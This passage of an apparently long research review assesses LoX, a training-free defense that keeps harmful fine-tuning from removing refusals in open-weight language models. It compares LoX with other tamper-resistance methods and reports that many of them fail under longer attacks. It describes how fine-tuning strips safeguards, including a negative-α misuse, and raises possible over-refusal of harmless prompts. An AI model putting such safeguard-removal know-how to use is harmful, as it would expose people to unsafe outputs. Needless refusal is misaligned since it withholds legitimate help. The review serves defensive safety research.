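| LoX, α = 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 2.33 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
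| All directions (ExPO), α = 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 1.93 | 1.35 | 1.62 |

LoX reduced quality less than ExPO did, but the comparison puts ExPO at a disadvantage because α = 1.25 is well above 0.5, where Zheng and colleagues stopped their search. There are no quality scores for full-rank extrapolation at α = 0.5, the setting where it did best on Identity Shifting. On the Llama model with 22,500 alignment examples, helpfulness fell from 1.36 to 1.18 with either method.

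The aligned models were poor assistants to begin with, so it's hard to know how large the loss would be in a good one. Much of the loss seems to disappear with fine-tuning, since the LoX version scored slightly higher than the undefended one after fine-tuning on Dolly.

The refusals also became very short. The LoX model answered only "No" to a request for a fake news story inciting racial hatred, and "None" to a request for a guide to committing a hit-and-run. These count as perfect refusals in the ASR, though a developer would probably want the model to explain the refusal or offer help with something legitimate. At α = 1.5, the answers turned into nonsense, such as "Your post will be checked for soreness".

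Perin and colleagues did not measure whether LoX also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Other safety training can do this. Bianchi and colleagues gave their models 50 safe prompts from a test called XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and found that training on too many safety examples made the models reject prompts that merely resembled harmful ones. LoX strengthens the effect of safety training without adding any examples of requests the model should not refuse, and some of the fall in helpfulness may come from refusing harmless requests. Running XSTest before and after applying LoX would be an easy way to check.

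### The safety landscape

Perin and colleagues explain their results with a map of how ASR changes as the weights change. They adapted it from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. It shows the function

F(a, b) = ASR(θ_align + a·d₁ + b·d₂)

Each pair of numbers a and b gives a complete model. The direction d₁ runs from the aligned model to the LoX model. The direction d₂ is the average of those two models' fine-tuning paths, with any part along d₁ removed. Both directions have length 1.

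On the maps for Alpaca and GSM8K, the aligned model sits in a narrow area of low ASR, and fine-tuning moves it into a nearby area where it complies with harmful requests. The LoX model sits in a wider area of low ASR and stays there after a similar movement. Perin and colleagues infer that LoX works by moving the model to a flatter region, where changes to the weights damage safety less.

The map covers only two of about seven billion directions, and both were chosen because they relate to the result. It supports the claim that the LoX model lies farther from the edge along the path of these particular fine-tuning runs, which nearly restates the lower ASR. It doesn't show that the model's surroundings are flatter in general. Peng and colleagues moved four chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, in random directions and found that each kept its refusals within a surrounding "safety basin"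 and lost them abruptly outside it. An aligned model can therefore be flat in many directions and still fail when fine-tuning moves it in a bad one.

Peng and colleagues also turned the idea into a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety of nearby models along three random directions. Calculating it before and after LoX would show whether nearby models had become safer overall. Perin and colleagues don't report such a score, and neither their maps nor their main tests include a comparison with random directions.

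The maps are easy to overread for two reasons. The fine-tuned models do not lie exactly on the slice, so each is plotted at its projection, and the ASR shown there is that of a different model. A model with low ASR may also have low ability. Peng and colleagues found that capability declines gradually as the weights move away from the original, even where safety stays flat. Perin and colleagues left out the areas where models broke completely, but they did not map answer quality in the rest.

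In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) classify LoX among other defenses and accept the flat-region explanation without testing it. They argue that this kind of protection holds only within a limited region, and that enough further training will move the model out of it. LoX gave no protection in the GSM8K runs at the highest learning rate, which is consistent with that view.

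## How LoX compares with other defenses, and what it cannot protect

Researchers usually sort defenses against fine-tuning by whether they act before, during or after it. A developer can apply the first kind alone, before releasing the model, but the other two depend on whoever runs the fine-tuning. LoX is one of many defenses that act before release, but unlike most of them, it doesn't retrain the model.

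### Training against simulated damage

The usual way to defend a model before release is to disturb it in ways that imitate fine-tuning and train it to keep refusing. Zloczower and colleagues describe several versions. Vaccine, by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, disturbs the model's internal activations while training it on refusals. Booster, from the same group, simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes the model for how much that step improves its fit to harmful answers. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks and trains the model to keep its safeguards afterward.

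Long simulations are expensive because TAR computes a new attack for every update of the defended model. Patcher, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the real model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

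L(θ) = w · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − w) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is low when the model reproduces the safe answers in the training data, and w sets how much the damaged version counts. After a fixed number of updates, Patcher computes a new δ and repeats the process. The paper bounds the resulting error in the training signal. Simulating too short an attack adds an error proportional to the learning rate, while reusing an old attack adds an error proportional to the square of the learning rate. Reuse therefore adds less error when the learning rate is small.

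The table shows ASR on AdvBench after full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three harmful datasets.

| Training before release | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary training, and Booster made no clear difference. Patcher helped a lot on dataset A but very little on dataset C. The headline 67.5% reduction is the relative drop on dataset A.

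LoX avoids all this training, so it needs no simulated attacks or harmful training data. Perin and colleagues point out that a defense built into safety training doesn't help a developer who has already completed an expensive alignment process. LoX requires both the base and the aligned weights, one decomposition per matrix, and enough testing to choose k and α. The Patcher experiments did not include LoX, and the published results for the two methods come from different models and attacks, so the methods can't be ranked.

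### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the same difference between aligned and base weights as LoX, but use it during fine-tuning. They split each weight change ΔW into a part along the alignment update and a remainder, and penalize the remainder:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

C is the projection onto the alignment direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning can move the model freely along the direction that safety training took, but the penalty discourages movement perpendicular to it.

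The penalty is based on Yang and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7B kept its refusals when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, but lost them quickly when the weights moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The similarity would be clearly negative if fine-tuning strongly counteracted the alignment update, so the result fits dilution better. However, a single value for the whole update could hide opposition in its main directions.

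In a news-classification task with 10% harmful examples mixed in, AsFT reduced harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) used AsFT as a baseline when fine-tuning on GSM8K and found a much larger loss of accuracy. The paper's ASR averages results over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt.

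| Model | ASR, no defense → AsFT | Math accuracy, no defense → AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.78% → 5.27% | 41.17% → 19.71% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.04% → 0.86% | 45.94% → 28.43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62% → 3.72% | 67.32% → 71.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.37% → 4.77% | 69.75% → 36.62% |

On three of the four models, the penalty prevented much of the learning that the fine-tuning was meant to produce. In its main test, LoX lowered accuracy on the same math problems by less than one point, probably because it doesn't restrict later training. Kim and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which reduced ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 6.90% while keeping accuracy at 38.99%. That method also requires control of the fine-tuning.

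### Repairing the model afterwards

*CSULoRA* uses the same weight difference to correct a LoRA adapter after someone has trained it. The method finds the main input and output directions of the alignment update, keeping enough to cover 95% of the update's squared size. It then splits the adapter into four parts, according to whether each part's inputs and outputs lie within those directions. The part that lies within both stays as it is, and each of the others shrinks by the factor

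γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

E is the squared size of the part in question. E_ref is the squared size of the untouched part plus 5% of the adapter's total. A part shrinks by half when E equals E_ref, and by more when E is larger.

LoX starts from the same subtraction but treats a much smaller part of the result as safety-related. In its main test model, it enlarges only six directions, and even the top ten hold about 15% of the update's squared size (0.387²).

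The correction worked well on the two models tested, which had been fine-tuned on instruction data containing 5% unsafe examples. Fine-tuning raised ASR on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 2.69% to 60.58%, and the correction lowered it to 1.73%. Instruction-following rose from 73.57% to 82.96% with fine-tuning, then fell to 79.20% after the correction. On Gemma-3-4B-it, the correction lowered ASR from 48.85% to 1.35% and slightly improved instruction-following. ASR was measured here by searching for common refusal phrases, a cruder test than the judge model used in the LoX experiments.

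*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the repair most like LoX. It extracts the main components of a model's "safety vectors" and adds them to the fine-tuned model. It chooses the number of components for each layer by measuring how densely that layer encodes safety, whereas LoX uses the same k throughout. If fine-tuning changed the weights in the same way whether or not a given set of directions had already been added, adding them before or after fine-tuning would produce the same model. In this sense, LoX is a repair made before anyone knows how much damage fine-tuning will do.

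Zhou and colleagues report that their safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the LoX account that fine-tuning erodes the subspace. They also report that the subspace is separate from general abilities, which conflicts with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the top directions carry useful skills as well as harmful behavior.

Other repairs involve some retraining. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scale each layer up and down and count how often the model refuses. They pick the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the one that most reduces them. After fine-tuning, they train a small adapter on those two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. When the model is in use, a score based on its internal state determines whether each request goes through the adapter.

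Across training sets with 0% to 20% harmful examples, this defense cut a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rate of unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08%. Accuracy on the user's task, sentiment classification, stayed at about 92%. A company that hosts the model can enforce the defense, but someone who holds the weights can leave the adapter out.

### Fifteen defenses and longer training

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defenses by what they try to prevent. Twelve, including LoX, try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three let it learn but try to make harmful training ruin its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

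A second classification concerns how each defense represents a future attacker. Vaccine belongs to a family that seeks a region of weights where small changes do little damage:

min over θ of [ max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) ]

The inner step finds the change δ, within an allowed set Δ, that most harms the model's alignment. The outer step adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm, while L_c preserves general ability. Vaccine applies δ to activations instead of weights.

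Unlike the trained methods, LoX does not solve this problem. It has no set Δ and does not search for damaging changes and correct for them. Zloczower and colleagues call it a "training-free analogue" of the family because, on Perin and colleagues' account, it also moves the model to a flatter region. The comparison therefore depends on the limited safety maps in the LoX paper.

The other families of defenses remove harmful information from the model's activations, simulate an attack as Booster and TAR do, or make the model lose ability when it learns harmful behavior. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all of them are designed for a limited attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

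To test this, they continued harmful fine-tuning on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied six defenses to each model under three training settings, giving 72 defended runs. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. Every defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. The clearest failure was on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under the most aggressive setting, where the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

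One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B-β, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. VAA trains against weight changes and gives extra attention to the safety examples that the model handles worst. But it had already reduced Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 despite VAA, as the model lost much of its general ability.

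LoX was not among the six defenses tested. It might be expected to fail in the same way because it shares a design with Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning, a third method from the same family. That evidence is reasonable but indirect, especially since the one defense that did not fail also comes from this family. The experiment used one harmful dataset and a single run per setting, so it provides little evidence about how the defenses would perform under harmless fine-tuning.

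### How durability claims fail

*TamperBench*, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, covers nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. All 21 models tested, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were vulnerable to at least one kind, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model it defended scored only about 0.18 on a knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

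Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. Booster and three others changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. When the researchers tuned Booster against a much weaker attack, it cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every tuned defense.

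Small differences in how a defense is tested can also overturn a result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original test of RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal response to harmful material toward random noise. They used the same released model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples and ran the test five times. In two of the settings, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR had the same problem. Changes to the training software or the format of the test questions could also alter the conclusions.

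Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a defense can withstand. They compare this to rating a safe to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. LoX lacks such a statement. Its threat model allows any fine-tuning procedure, but its tests cover only a few datasets and settings.

Independent tests of LoX are hard to find. Zloczower and colleagues classify it without testing it, and neither *TamperBench* nor the comparison by Kim and colleagues includes it. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) lists it among defenses that act before fine-tuning, but uses other methods for comparison in its experiments. Independent tests matter because defenses of this kind have often done badly in them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training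 steps, but that the best defenses withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

### When the base model is public

Even if LoX worked perfectly, it could not stop someone who has an unaligned model from using that model instead. In their ethics statement, Perin and colleagues consider whether someone could misuse LoX by setting α to a negative number, which would weaken a model's refusals. They answer that applying LoX requires an unaligned model, so anyone able to misuse it this way already has a model without safeguards and gains nothing.

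LoX cannot stop someone from making a model without refusals if the base model is public, because they can start from the base model instead. The base models in the LoX experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are both public.

An attacker loses little by starting from the base model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached worst-case harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.90, whether they were base or chat models. An attacker might still prefer the chat model if its later training added abilities the base model lacks, and LoX could then be an obstacle.

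LoX is more clearly useful to people who aren't trying to remove the safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on customer emails has no reason to switch to the base model, and probably wants to keep the refusals. Qi and colleagues call this the average-case problem, as opposed to the worst-case problem of stopping every attacker. It may also be easier to solve. CRL, one of the defenses in *TamperBench*, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average under malicious attacks. But LoX's own results on harmless data varied widely between models.

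LoX makes more sense as protection against deliberate attacks when the developer keeps the base model private. If the developer publishes only the chat model, an attacker has to work with the weights LoX has changed, though longer training may still defeat LoX. If the developer only sells access to fine-tuning, it can also screen the data, restrict the training or repair the result. LoX would then be an extra layer that needs no training. But the main experiment compared LoX with SafeInst as an alternative, so the results don't show how much LoX would add to a defense already in place.

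Keeping the base model private also means that only its developer can apply LoX. When the base and chat models are both public, a company that wants to fine-tune the chat model can apply LoX first.
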